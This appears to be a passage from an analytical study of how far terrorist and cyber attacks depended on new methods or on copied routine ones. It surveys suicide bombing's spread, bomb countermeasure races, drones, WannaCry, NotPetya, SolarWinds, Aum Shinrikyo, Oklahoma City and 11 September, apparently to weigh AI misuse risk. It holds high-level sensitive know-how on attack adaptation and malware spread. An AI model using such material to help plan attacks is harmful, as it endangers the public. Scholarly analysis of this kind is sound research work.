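A tactic used in few attacks can also cause a large share of the deaths. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz cites figures from the political scientist Robert Pape showing that suicide attacks made up 3% of terrorist attacks from 1980 to 2001 but caused almost 48% of the deaths. The average suicide attack therefore killed about 30 times as many people as the average non-suicide attack.

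The share of these deaths caused by routine methods depends on how we classify suicide bombing. If we count all suicide bombings as novel, routine methods caused slightly more than half of the deaths. But suicide bombing was new only in the first few years of the period, and most of the groups that used it had copied it from others. If we count only the earliest attacks as novel, the routine share is much higher.

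The second way of counting seems better for judging what abilities the attackers needed. But it assumes that a group could easily adopt the tactic once others had shown that it worked. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, investigated that assumption.

### How suicide bombing spread

Nineteenth-century anarchists and Japanese kamikaze pilots had carried out suicide attacks of a sort, but the modern campaigns began in Lebanon. Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed Shiite group, launched its first suicide attack in November 1982, and its 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut made the tactic famous.

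Many terrorist groups never adopted suicide bombing. The materials cost very little, so money was not the obstacle, but Horowitz describes the tactic as demanding for an organisation. A group has to find people who will kill themselves, persuade them to go through with it, and manage without them afterwards. It also has to change its training, since a suicide attacker doesn't need to know how to escape or withstand interrogation.

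He used a database from the RAND Corporation and the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism, which listed 823 groups active between 1968 and July 2006. He kept only the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person, to exclude groups that existed in little more than name. Of these, 41 (about 18%) had used suicide bombing.

Groups with strong links to al-Qaeda were more likely to have adopted suicide bombing, and so were religious groups. Horowitz thinks religion mattered partly because it connected groups in different countries and helped them share what they knew. However, 69 of the 75 religious groups were Islamic, and none of the other six adopted the tactic, so the data can't separate the effect of religion in general from the effect of belonging to one set of connected groups.

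Some groups learned directly from others. Before al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, Osama bin Laden sent senior commanders to learn from Hezbollah, despite their religious differences, and reportedly told them to study the Marine barracks attack. In 1992, Israel deported 415 Palestinians to Lebanon, most of them members of Hamas, and they apparently trained with Hezbollah there. Hamas also seems to have borrowed one technique from reports about the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, without direct contact.

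Nearly every group that adopted suicide bombing by the summer of 2006 had a direct or indirect link to an earlier user. Horowitz acknowledges that some groups may have decided to adopt it before looking for a teacher, but he reasonably replies that they would not have needed a teacher if there had been nothing difficult to learn. The argument from precedent is supported by the great harm these groups did with a method they had not invented. It is weakened by the fact that al-Qaeda, which had money, weapons and committed members, still thought it worth sending people to learn the method in person.

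### Capable groups that did not adopt

The Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland, was one of the most technically capable groups of its time, but it never adopted suicide bombing. Neither did ETA, the Basque separatist group. Fatah, long the leading Palestinian faction, adopted it only during the second intifada, years after its younger rivals.

Horowitz argues that established groups have habits and hierarchies that make it harder for them to adopt new tactics. People who owe their position to skill at one kind of attack have reason to resist another. The IRA also judged its operations partly by whether its own members survived, which ruled out suicide attacks, though it did sometimes force other people to drive bombs to their targets.

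The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca argue instead that groups like the IRA avoided suicide attacks because they feared losing local support if they killed too many civilians. Horowitz objects that the Tamil Tigers depended on their population about as much, yet carried out 191 suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003. They often attacked well-protected targets instead of civilians, and the IRA could have done the same.

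Horowitz estimated how likely groups of different ages were to adopt the tactic. For religious groups, the probability was 50% to 60% up to age five, 27% at fifteen and 15% at twenty-two. For other groups, it never exceeded 7.5%, and age made no significant difference.

Part of the apparent effect of age in these estimates could be an effect of when the group existed, because Horowitz measured age as the number of years between a group's founding and 2006. A group with an age of five was founded in 2001, when suicide bombing was already popular, while one with an age of 36 was founded in 1970 and might have broken up before Hezbollah's first attack. Horowitz responds with a list of how old the adopters were when they first used the tactic, which he says shows a tendency towards young groups even in the early years. But the list leaves out the groups that did not adopt, so it cannot show whether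 young groups were more likely to adopt than old ones.

Whichever explanation is right, this case is not evidence that the IRA couldn't learn. It may have been able to switch but seen no good reason to, like the burglars who gave up for the day.

### What a new tactic is worth

Psychologists who study creativity have tried to separate the qualities that make a new method useful to a criminal. David and Arthur Cropley, in *Creativity and Crime*, describe creativity as producing something novel that serves its creator's goals, which may be terrible. They and their colleague James Kaufman use the term "malevolent creativity" for creativity that deliberately harms others.

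This approach, known as functional creativity, can be used to judge a method as one might judge a new product. A method is novel if it is new, relevant if it achieves what its user wanted, and elegant if it is neat and well worked out. It can have one of these qualities without the others. In 1963, armed Venezuelan militants seized paintings by Cézanne, Van Gogh and others and promised to return them once the country's oil was free from the United States. Dolnik points out that paintings are in some ways more convenient than human hostages because they don't need to be fed. The plan was novel and somewhat elegant, but it was never likely to free the oil. An ordinary shooting is not novel, but it may achieve exactly what the gunman intended.

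A new tactic helps an attacker largely because defenders have prepared for something else. This advantage fades because defenders who have seen the tactic can look for it, and it may fail after a few uses.

A group that copies a new tactic gains more if it does so well before defenders adapt. Suppose one group attacks once a month with a new tactic that works 60% of the time, and after six months defenders find a response that cuts the success rate to 10%. The group can expect about four successes in the first year, nearly all of them before the response. A second group that copies the tactic in the fifth month gets only two attempts at the higher rate and can expect about two successes by the end of the year.

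Aircraft hijackings show both adaptation and imitation. In 1972, the United States began screening passengers and luggage at all its airports and agreed with Cuba to return hijacked aircraft. Attempted hijackings in the country fell from 31 to three in the first year after these measures took effect. Then, in August 1980, hijackers trying to reach Cuba found a way to threaten a crew without a metal weapon. According to Dolnik, at least a dozen attempts used the same method within the next two weeks. So even when new defences forced somebody to adapt, most of the people who used the adaptation had only heard about it.

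### Coding attacks for novelty

In *Measuring Tactical Innovation in Terrorist Attacks*, Logan, Ligon and Derrick (2019) studied a large sample of attacks and found that novelty, relevance and elegance were three separate dimensions, related to different characteristics of the attacks. This supports the claim that an attack can be new without being effective.

In *Cultural Potency and Unique Proficiency*, a 2017 conference paper, researchers coded 3,569 attacks for signs of innovation and performance. They found that two factors, cultural potency and unique proficiency, explained most of the variation. These may not be the only dimensions, or the best ones, because the results depend on which features the coders record.

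In a later study, *Constraints to malevolent innovation in terrorist attacks* (2021), Logan, Damadzic and colleagues examined how constraints affect terrorist groups. Their results suggest that internal constraints encourage a group to use novel tactics, but either internal or external constraints can make an attack fail. A group may therefore try new tactics because it is in difficulty, and that difficulty may also cause the attack to fail.

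Novel attacks are also not necessarily very deadly. Suicide bombing was new and very deadly in the early 1980s, but the nerve-gas attack by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed fewer people than many ordinary bombings have.

Coders can see what happened in an attack but usually not where the idea came from. Dolnik mentions a way of smuggling a gun onto an aircraft that appeared in the comic strip *Dick Tracy* and directly inspired at least two hijackers in 1980. Someone who knew only the details of the hijackings might have credited the hijackers with the idea.

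### The case that groups innovate constantly

Argentino, Maher and Winter (2021) take a very different view from Dolnik's. In *Violent Extremist Innovation*, a report from the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation at King's College London, they say that terrorists are "constantly innovating to circumvent the state". They compared salafi-jihadists, such as the Islamic State and al-Qaeda, with racially and ethnically motivated extremists, and found that both movements celebrate innovation in their propaganda and doctrine.

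Extremists can praise innovation without innovating. Argentino and colleagues note that most of the racially motivated extremists will, if pushed, buy what they need instead of making it. But a better argument for their view goes back to the political scientist Martha Crenshaw in the 1980s. Kfir (2020), in *Counterterrorism and Terrorist Innovation*, summarises the argument as saying that governments adapt to terrorist violence, and a group that cannot change in response may disappear.

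If Crenshaw is right, a survey of all attacks could be misleading. Most groups might be unimaginative and short-lived, filling the records with familiar attacks, while the few that lasted long enough to do the most harm survived because they kept changing their methods. Attacks would then look conservative overall, even though a long campaign required innovation.

Crenshaw also had a broader idea of what can change. GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology, quotes her description of innovation as the adoption of "new patterns of behaviours". Kfir explains that she distinguished three types:

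| Type of innovation | What changes | Kfir's example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | How the group hopes to reach its goal | Al-Qaeda relied less on its own attacks and more on spreading its ideology through affiliates |
| Organisational | How the group is structured | Al-Qaeda allowed local branches some independence within a hierarchy |
| Tactical | Weapons, targets and methods of attack | The IRA improved its use of bombs |

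She accepted that strategic and tactical innovation can be hard to tell apart. A list of weapons and targets would miss much of the first two types, so Dolnik's survey could be accurate about tactics and still understate how much groups changed.

Some of these changes took little imagination. When Twitter began removing accounts of an Islamic State media outlet, the group took the obvious step of opening new ones under variations of the name. As Twitter got better at finding these, the group spread its material across many official and unofficial accounts, which kept the propaganda available when some of them went down.

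### Bombs and countermeasures

The best evidence of serious adaptation comes from contests over bombs. Dolnik describes a 25-year "mini-arms race" between the IRA and the British army. The IRA began setting off bombs by remote control, and the army learned to detect and block the signals. The IRA changed its equipment, the army countered the change, and the IRA responded again, this time using electronics that anyone could buy. No manual written at the start could have covered the whole contest, because neither side knew what the other would do.

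A similar contest took place in Iraq and Afghanistan over roadside bombs, a leading cause of death among American and allied troops. The troops got jammers and better-protected vehicles, and insurgents responded by changing how they built, hid and triggered the bombs. American officials said some of the most dangerous bombs in Iraq used parts from Iran. If so, the insurgents imported part of their response instead of devising all of it.

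Argentino and colleagues describe another contest, over suicide vehicle bombs in Iraq and Syria. Likely targets became better fortified after the attacks of the 2000s, so attackers turned to larger, better-protected vehicles, which took technical expertise and considerable resources. When forces fighting the Islamic State blocked roads and junctions during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa, the group used drones to find routes for its drivers in real time.

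The Islamic State's drivers used a well-established method, but it would often have failed if nobody had been able to find a way around a new roadblock. This need to handle obstacles during an attack counts against premise 2.

Crenshaw's argument about survival is less convincing as a general rule. November 17, a Greek group, was active for about three times as long as Aum Shinrikyo, although Dolnik found its methods conservative. Shining Path, which fought a long and very bloody insurgency in Peru, also used conservative methods. In the early 1990s, it had a yearly budget of $20 million to $100 million, compared with $6 million to $10 million for the far more inventive IRA. A group can evidently last for years and do enormous harm with simple methods, at least if the state it fights fails to stop them.

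Dolnik also doubts that pressure alone produces radical innovation. He thinks groups under pressure are more likely to adjust their usual methods, choose a wider range of targets or attack more intensely. The strongest sign that a group would innovate radically was a fascination with a particular weapon or with technology itself. He based these conclusions on only four detailed cases, supplemented by examples from other groups, so they are closer to hypotheses than established results.

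What looks like adaptation can also come from different groups each doing what they always did. Dolnik points out that the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, the most active terrorist hijackers, never turned to bombing airliners in flight, although many writers have said that terrorists responded to airport screening by bombing airliners instead of hijacking them. The Front's members tried to avoid screening by such means as rushing through checkpoints or climbing the airport fence. Sabotage attacks on airliners rose from nine in the 1960s, with 286 deaths, to twelve in the 1980s, with 1,144, which seems to fit the idea of a switch. But the groups that bombed the most airliners had never hijacked any, and there had been at least 46 such bombings in the 25 years before airports installed metal detectors.

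### Vehicle attacks and drones

Argentino and colleagues chose two recent innovations to study, driving vehicles into crowds and using drones. Neither shows much invention.

Driving into a crowd takes a vehicle and basic driving skill. Argentino and colleagues say Sunni Islamist terrorists first used it as an attack in its own right in 2008, in Israel. But Dolnik, writing in 2006, had already recorded attacks of this kind at Karachi airport in 1971 and by Palestinian Islamic Jihad in the early 1990s. He was surprised that terrorists did not use such simple methods more often.

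Knowing about vehicle attacks was evidently not enough to make people carry them out. In 2010 an al-Qaeda magazine urged its readers to try them, but this had no immediate effect. The turning point was the 2016 attack in Nice, which was followed by others in several European cities. Argentino and colleagues attribute the spread mainly to imitation of successful attackers rather than instructions from above. People with quite different ideologies also took up the tactic, including the man who drove a van into Muslims outside a London mosque in 2017. He wanted revenge for an attack by Islamic State supporters and used a method they had made familiar.

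The tactic is too simple to vary much. Argentino and colleagues expect each attack to help the police adjust, which would make later attacks less likely to succeed.

Hezbollah flew Iranian-supplied drones over Israel in 2005. The Islamic State later adapted small drones to carry explosives, an organised effort for which it gave a research unit substantial funds. The physical damage was mostly modest, but a reporter with Iraqi troops in Mosul said they feared the sound of the drones more than the sight of armoured vehicle bombs.

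The Islamic State's scouting drones were probably more useful. They were commercial models that needed no alteration, but using them well took skill, so the group set up schools to teach it. Racially motivated extremists had done much less with drones by 2021. They had filmed rallies, and the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch had used a drone to scout one of them. Argentino and colleagues knew of no drone attack by such extremists, and none by salafi-jihadists outside a war zone, although the director of the FBI had warned in 2018 that one was likely soon. Drones have since become much more common in war, so the examples up to 2021 may understate what armed groups can do by 2026.

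The following table summarises what the groups contributed in each case.

| Change | Main source of the method | What the group had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda adopts suicide bombing | Hezbollah | Learn from experienced people and reorganise |
| The IRA keeps its bombs working | Its own experts and commercial electronics | Adapt repeatedly |
| Vehicle attacks spread in Europe | Earlier attackers | Copy |
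| Hezbollah flies drones over Israel | Iran | Import and operate them |
| The Islamic State arms small drones | Commercial products | Adapt them |
| The Islamic State scouts with drones | Commercial products | Find a use for them and train operators |

None of these was an invention. Hezbollah's first suicide campaign comes closer, but it too had precedents.

### Who does the adapting

Even in an inventive group, very few people may do the inventing. In 1985, the British army estimated that the IRA relied on four or five master bomb-makers for its entire campaign. Hamas owed its early ability to carry out suicide bombings largely to one engineer. Dolnik concluded that the quality of a group's members mattered much more than their number, and that a group could suddenly become dangerous if it happened to recruit the right person.

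This resembles cybercrime, where one developer can keep a tool working for many customers. But an insurgent group that loses its expert may have more trouble replacing him than a criminal who can look for another seller online.

The people who carry out the attacks often need much less skill, though this depends on the target. During the second intifada, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad recruited supporters for particular suicide attacks and trained them only briefly, mostly to strengthen their commitment. Horowitz suggests this was possible because the groups attacked civilians and could tolerate more failures. The Tamil Tigers, who often attacked well-defended targets, sent their best recruits for special training and chose their suicide attackers from them.

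## Whether the costliest attacks needed invention

A few attacks do far more damage than the rest, so most attacks could rely on routine methods while the worst depend on invention. We can check this by asking the same four questions about some of the worst attacks: what was new, who devised it, what was routine, and whether the attack would have done similar damage without the new element.

To answer the last question, we again remove only what the attackers or their colleagues added and keep whatever they could have bought or copied. We count a combination of old methods as new if nobody had put them together before.

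### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry was ransomware that spread between computers by itself. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official inquiry into the attack's effects on the English health service, it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries from 12 May 2017. It disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, most of which run hospitals, and infected 595 GP practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five emergency departments had to send some patients elsewhere. The Department of Health did not know the cost of the disruption when the report came out, but later estimated it at £92 million.

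WannaCry spread using an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published a month earlier. Microsoft had already issued a fix, and the health service's technology agency had sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install it. Most of the infected NHS computers ran a supported version of Windows but lacked the fix. Amyas Morse, who headed the audit office, called WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated attack", IBTimes UK reported.

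The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Whoever was responsible took a common form of extortion and added a way of spreading that they had not devised. The addition mattered a great deal, because ordinary ransomware gangs have to get into each organisation separately and could hardly have reached 100 countries in a day. But it took little originality, as self-spreading programs had existed since the 1980s and anyone could download the exploit.

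NotPetya followed in June 2017 and used the same exploit, but the attackers put more work into it. They got into the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program, so the program's users installed the malware with an update. NotPetya also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to others, including ones patched against the exploit. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. The White House put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion, and the American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence.

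Each part of NotPetya had been used before in some form, but the combination seems to have been necessary for damage on that scale. Many companies had installed the fix after WannaCry, so a simple copy of WannaCry would have spread less well. Hackers could perhaps have done similar harm within Ukraine by breaking into companies one at a time, but they probably could not have done so much harm elsewhere that way.

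### A worm as an offender

A worm is malware that spreads by itself. Among recorded crimes, worm attacks come closest to being carried out with no ability to handle unfamiliar situations during the attack. A worm runs a fixed procedure on every computer it can reach, and if the procedure fails on one, it tries another.

A worm can spread quickly even if almost all of its attempts fail. Suppose that each infected computer tries 1,000 others and that one in 100 of them is vulnerable. Each infected computer then infects ten more, so starting from one computer, the fifth round alone produces 100,000 new infections. A burglar who failed at 99% of houses would probably give up. The outbreak shrinks only if vulnerable computers become so rare that each infected computer infects fewer than one other on average. If owners fixed 19 out of every 20 vulnerable computers, one in 2,000 would still be vulnerable,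 each infected computer would infect an average of half a computer, and the outbreak would die out.

NotPetya could use stolen passwords to reach computers on which the exploit failed. Experienced offenders in Cornish's account similarly have alternatives ready for foreseeable trouble. NotPetya's developers had foreseen the trouble, so the program only had to try both routes.

Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. On the first evening of the attack, Marcus Hutchins, the former botnet owner, found the address in the code and registered it, and WannaCry stopped locking devices. A programmer could have removed the check and released a new version, but the copies already running could not change their own code.

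The National Audit Office thinks the attack could have caused more disruption without this kill-switch. By mid-September, the health service had identified another 92 organisations whose systems had contacted the address. Some may have had infected computers that the kill-switch kept from locking, while others may have contacted the address as part of their own security work.

The kill-switch worked so well because every copy of the program had the same weakness. NotPetya had no equivalent. Researchers soon found that a file with a particular name would protect a computer, but somebody had to put it on each machine in advance.

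Worms are good evidence that a program can do great damage without dealing with anything unexpected. But it helped that thousands of organisations ran the same software with the same flaw. The people who wrote the worms also knew roughly what their programs would encounter, and could plan for it in advance. A finance manager is much less predictable than an unpatched copy of Windows, and may ask which deal a payment is for.

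NotPetya may also have done more harm because it couldn't respond to circumstances. It spread to Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, though its creators may not have wanted it to. A human intruder could have left a network after realizing it belonged to the wrong company.

### SolarWinds and Change Healthcare

SolarWinds is an American company whose software helps organisations manage their computer networks. In December 2020, it emerged that hackers had added a backdoor to one of its programs by breaking into the system used to build it. SolarWinds had distributed the altered program as an ordinary update. About 18,000 customers installed it, but the hackers then exploited only a small fraction of them, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The American government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

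NotPetya had already arrived hidden in an update three years earlier. The hackers' own contribution was to tamper with the program as it was being built, without its programmers noticing, and then to stay hidden for months. This took much more adaptation than WannaCry, because they had to fit their methods to one company's systems.

Nobody has a good figure for the total loss. The hackers were after information, and governments rarely publish what their stolen secrets were worth.

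The campaign provides some evidence on the fourth question. In January 2021, the acting head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said about 30% of the victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds. The hackers reached them in other ways, such as guessing passwords. Some of the spying would therefore have happened without the altered update, although probably against fewer targets and with a greater risk of discovery.

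The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024, by contrast, used no new methods, as far as public accounts show. The company processes payments and insurance claims for much of American health care, and many hospitals and pharmacies could not get paid while its systems were down. The head of its parent company, UnitedHealth, told Congress that the attackers had used stolen login details on a remote-access service that did not require a second proof of identity. They then launched ransomware rented from an established service.

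UnitedHealth estimated that the attack on Change Healthcare cost it about $3.1 billion in 2024. SC Media's *Jaguar Land Rover ransomware attack had $2.8B economic impact in UK* gives a similar figure, more than $3 billion, for what Change reportedly paid out to health-care providers. That figure doesn't measure the loss, because money that keeps a hospital running has not been destroyed. The damage was large because so many organisations depended on one company, and the attackers did not need an original method to benefit from that.

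### What is known about Jaguar Land Rover

Many firms also depended on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker that hackers attacked in late August 2025. The BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts* reports that the attack stopped production for five weeks and affected about 5,000 businesses. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that assesses such events, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). More than half of that fell on JLR, and the rest on its suppliers and local businesses.

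The estimate is less certain than its range suggests. JLR had not said what type of attack it was, so the researchers had to make assumptions, and recovery takes much longer from ransomware than from data theft. According to teiss, the insurance industry funds the centre, and other analysts thought JLR was losing about £50 million a week. Over six weeks, that comes to £300 million, less than a third of the centre's figure for the company. The centre's figure also includes recovery costs and a slow return to full production, which may explain some of the difference.

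The centre's record doesn't suggest that it exaggerates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* praises the detail in the centre's earlier assessment of attacks on British retailers. The centre estimated that those attacks had cost between £270 million and £440 million, but Marks & Spencer and the Co-op put their own losses at £506 million.

We cannot answer the four questions for JLR. A group of hackers, thought to be young and English-speaking, claimed responsibility, but nobody had confirmed this when the estimate came out in October 2025. Such groups often use familiar tricks, but assuming the same here would be a guess, so the case cannot support either side.

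The attack does show that a defender's own precautions can account for some of the disruption. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) says that the company shut down its own systems to limit the attack. Similarly, of the 80 trusts that WannaCry disrupted, 46 had not reported an infection, and some of these had turned off email and other systems as a precaution. These decisions may well have been sensible, but they mean that an attacker can stop an organisation working without getting past every defence, because people who don't know how far an intruder has got may shut down systems themselves.

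### Aum Shinrikyo and Oklahoma City

Lives are a better measure of harm than money in most terrorist attacks. In August 2010, a US defence agency brought 15 specialists together to discuss innovation in attacks with "mass effect", which could mean at least 1,000 deaths, $10 billion in losses, or a severe psychological effect on the public. *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect* (Rasmussen and Hafez, 2010) summarises the discussion and includes several of the specialists' papers. The specialists agreed that terrorists usually innovated by gradually combining earlier innovations.

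Aum Shinrikyo came closer than most groups to inventing its methods from scratch. On 20 March 1995, members of the cult released sarin, a nerve agent, on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 12 people. The cult was unusually rich, with resources of about $1 billion. It had 26 university-trained scientists and had invested some $30 million in its sarin programme. It had already carried out at least 20 attacks with chemical or biological agents, many of which harmed nobody. The deadliest of these, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killed seven people.

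In his paper on Aum, Dolnik suggests that the cult would have killed many more people if it had put the same money and expertise into simpler weapons such as truck bombs. The police had largely left it alone for years, so defences had not forced it to look for new methods. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, was fascinated by futuristic weapons and even hoped to cause earthquakes. The cult also seems to have preferred weapons that killed without shedding blood. Its scientists were so anxious to please Asahara that they pursued his ideas when their own judgement should have stopped them.

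Even Aum fell back on a proven method when it was in a hurry. In March 1995, it learned that the police were about to raid its buildings. It tried a biological attack in a subway station, which failed, and five days later it used sarin, the only weapon it had used successfully on a large scale. The attack delayed the raid by one day.

Aum is decent evidence that seeking novelty can make a group less effective, but it is only one group, with a leader whom nobody dared to contradict. Dolnik also thinks that only the difficulty of the technology prevented much greater carnage, so a group that mastered it might do far more harm than any truck bomb. The comparison is also with a hypothetical Aum that was content with ordinary explosives, and such a cult might have differed from the real one in other ways.

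A month after the Tokyo attack, Timothy McVeigh blew up a truck outside a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people, 14 times as many as had died in the subway. He had a tiny fraction of Aum's resources, and he did not invent the idea. In *The Turner Diaries*, a novel that McVeigh owned, the hero destroys the FBI's headquarters with a truck bomb. In 1983, an extremist named Richard Snell planned to attack the same building in Oklahoma City, but the plot ended when a device blew up in its maker's hands.

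The criminologist Mark Hamm found no evidence that McVeigh had met Snell. But newspapers had reported Snell's plan in 1988, and the FBI later found one of the articles at the farm of James Nichols, whose brother Terry was McVeigh's accomplice.

The specialists disagreed about what was new. Stuart Wright, a sociologist, thought it was how the far right had adapted its ideology to issues such as gun control. Hamm thought it was the design of the bomb, which he credited to Snell. Both doubted the official account that McVeigh had only one accomplice, because they did not think he had the skill to build the bomb without expert help. If they are right, it is unclear who solved the technical problems.

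The attack would probably have done comparable damage without any new design, since a truck bomb had killed even more people at the Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983. McVeigh did say, however, that he ran out of one material while preparing the bomb and used another instead.

### The attacks of 11 September 2001

The September 11 attacks on New York and Washington are the strongest example of an attack that needed invention. Nobody had previously hijacked several airliners and crashed them into buildings. The attacks killed 2,976 people, and estimates of the economic loss range from $35 billion to $500 billion.

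The September 11 attacks combined methods and ideas that already existed. Palestinian militants had hijacked several aircraft within a few days in 1970, and suicide bombing had spread widely since the 1980s. Dolnik counted at least 22 occasions between 1973 and 2001 when somebody had considered flying an aircraft into a building. Only two of these schemes seem to have led to a crash, both by individuals in small planes who were not terrorists.

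Assaf Moghadam, a terrorism scholar who also wrote the workshop's paper on these attacks, writes in Lawfare that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed and his nephew Ramzi Yousef had worked for years on ways to attack several airliners. Mohammed was not yet a member of al-Qaeda when he proposed the operation to Osama bin Laden, who approved it, paid for it and helped choose the team. Al-Qaeda was unusual in welcoming proposals from outsiders. It also left much of the execution to skilled operatives who could improvise.

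Yousef had already attacked the World Trade Center in 1993 with a truck bomb, hoping to topple one tower onto the other. It killed six people. This is about as close as we have to a historical test of the fourth question, since a familiar method had failed to destroy the same target. The test is imperfect because a larger or better-placed bomb might have killed thousands. But al-Qaeda's other attacks had also killed far fewer people than September 11, so comparable damage without the new method seems unlikely.

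The method worked partly because everyone expected hijackers to negotiate. Rasmussen and Hafez point out that airport security concentrated on guns, bombs and other items useful for holding hostages for a long time. Passengers who expected a negotiation also had good reason to stay in their seats.

That reason disappeared the same morning. The first plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 (Janos, 2020, *How United Flight 93 Passengers Fought Back on 9/11*). Hijackers took over United Airlines Flight 93 at 9:28. CBS News, reporting the official commission's findings, says a dispatcher had warned the pilots about cockpit intrusions, but the message puzzled them and they asked for confirmation. The hijackers attacked two minutes later. The passengers learned about the World Trade Center from phone calls and decided to fight. They began their assault at 9:57, 71 minutes after the first crash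 and 29 minutes after the hijacking.

The hijacker at the controls improvised by rocking the plane and telling another to block the cockpit door. According to The Independent, the commission concluded that the passengers never got into the cockpit but forced the hijackers to abandon their attack on the White House or the Capitol.

New tactics lose their advantage as defenders learn about them, and on September 11 that took little more than an hour. The passengers on Flight 93 were lucky that their plane left late and their phones worked, so people on another plane might have taken longer to find out. But a new method does not need to work for long if the attacker uses it everywhere at once. Al-Qaeda had planned the hijackings to happen at nearly the same time, and three of the four planes had reached their targets before the passengers on Flight 93 acted.

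### Comparing the answers

| Attack | What was new | Who devised it | What was routine | Comparable damage without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Ransomware that spread itself with a leaked exploit | A US agency made the exploit, and WannaCry's authors put it to this use | The ransom demand and the use of a known vulnerability | Probably not, though the new step was small |
| NotPetya | The combination of a malicious update, the same exploit and stolen passwords | Hackers the US and UK linked to Russian military intelligence | Each part separately | Perhaps in Ukraine, but probably not worldwide |
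| SolarWinds | Hidden tampering with the building of a widely used program | Hackers the US linked to Russian foreign intelligence | Malicious updates and guessed passwords | Some of it, against fewer targets |
| Change Healthcare | Nothing publicly known | Not applicable | A stolen login and rented ransomware | Yes |
| Jaguar Land Rover | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Aum Shinrikyo | A terrorist group making and using a nerve agent | Aum's scientists adapted a known military weapon | Very little | Yes, and possibly more |
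| Oklahoma City | Perhaps the design of the bomb | Disputed | Truck bombing | Probably |
| 11 September | Crashing several hijacked airliners into buildings | Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, with bin Laden's support | Hijacking and suicide attacks | Probably not |

The two attacks with the largest estimated losses, NotPetya and 11 September, both relied on something new, which somewhat supports the idea that invention explains the worst attacks. But in both, planners had combined existing methods long before the attack began. NotPetya then needed no improvisation, and the hijackers seem to have needed much less than Mohammed had. The attacks on Change Healthcare and Oklahoma City also caused very serious harm, with little or no invention.

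We can't tell from eight famous attacks how often this happens. The workshop's organisers deliberately picked cases of innovation and tried to include many different types, so their list is not evidence that the worst attacks are usually innovative. Successful attacks are also more likely to become famous. Aum is the only failed innovation here, and the workshop's participants wanted more research on such failures. A fairer test would be to ask the four questions about every attack above some threshold, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

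Even the ranking of the cases is uncertain. The highest cost estimate for 11 September is 14 times the lowest, and SolarWinds has no reliable total. Deaths are easier to count, but injury figures for the Tokyo attack differ even within one volume. The workshop's summary gives several hundred injured, while Dolnik's paper gives 1,039.

The answers in the last column are still judgements about what would have happened. The 1993 truck bomb and the SolarWinds campaign's other victims provide some evidence, but most cases have nothing as good. Some answers also depend on how strictly we apply the rule. WannaCry's developers could download the exploit, and adding it to ransomware may have been so obvious that somebody else would soon have done it. If so, WannaCry belongs with the attacks that did not need invention.

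## The skill that written routines leave out

An attack that required no new method may still have been hard to carry out, just as a surgeon performing a century-old operation still has to find the artery in each patient. Premise 2 is about carrying methods out, so it could be false even if every method criminals use were decades old.

### Two kinds of knowledge

In 2007 Michael Kenney, who studies how drug traffickers and terrorists learn, interviewed 57 people in Britain and 31 in Spain, including militants, Islamic activists, police officers and intelligence officials. *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2008) uses two ancient Greek words for what terrorists have to know. Techne is abstract technical knowledge, which people can write down as a series of steps and teach anywhere. Mētis is practical, partly intuitive knowledge that people gain by doing something, including the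 cunning to cope with changing circumstances. A former police official told Kenney that building a bomb from internet instructions was like assembling furniture, which is easier for someone who has done it before.

Mētis combines tacit skill, a practical ability that written instructions do not convey, with the ability to handle new obstacles. A baker uses tacit skill when she tells by touch that dough is ready, even if it is her thousandth loaf and nothing about it is new to her. She needs the second ability if her oven breaks down halfway through. Premise 2 is about novelty, so a method that takes only tacit skill does not contradict it. But someone without the skill still can't use the method, which is a problem for premise 3, the claim that an AI system with the same repertoire could do what human offenders have done. Practice helps with both abilities, because a difficulty that was new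 the first time becomes familiar.

Mētis also varies from place to place. Two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had fought in Bosnia and trained at an elite al-Qaeda camp. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks, taught Hazmi and other operatives basic English phrases and how to rent an apartment. The two men were supposed to become pilots, but in California they made little progress with English, the language of their flying lessons, and Mihdhar went home to Yemen without permission. The planners chose other pilots, including three men who had lived in Germany for years and knew how to get by in the West.

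Kenney thinks the operation succeeded because the plotters kept fixing mistakes like these. They had to improvise a good deal beforehand, though the hijackers may not have had to improvise much on the day.

### What the manuals were worth

By the time of Kenney's interviews, militants had posted many bomb-making manuals online, and reporters and scholars often described them without asking whether they worked. Kenney spent most of a day reviewing several of them with an explosives adviser to the British and American governments. The adviser found mistakes that anyone who had specialised in chemistry at school should notice. He estimated that for every recipe that worked, four or five were "rubbish".

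A beginner could not tell the good recipes from the bad ones, and anyone who could probably did not need the manual. In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), Kenney challenged the common view that terrorists could reliably get operational knowledge from the internet, drawing on the distinction between techne and mētis.

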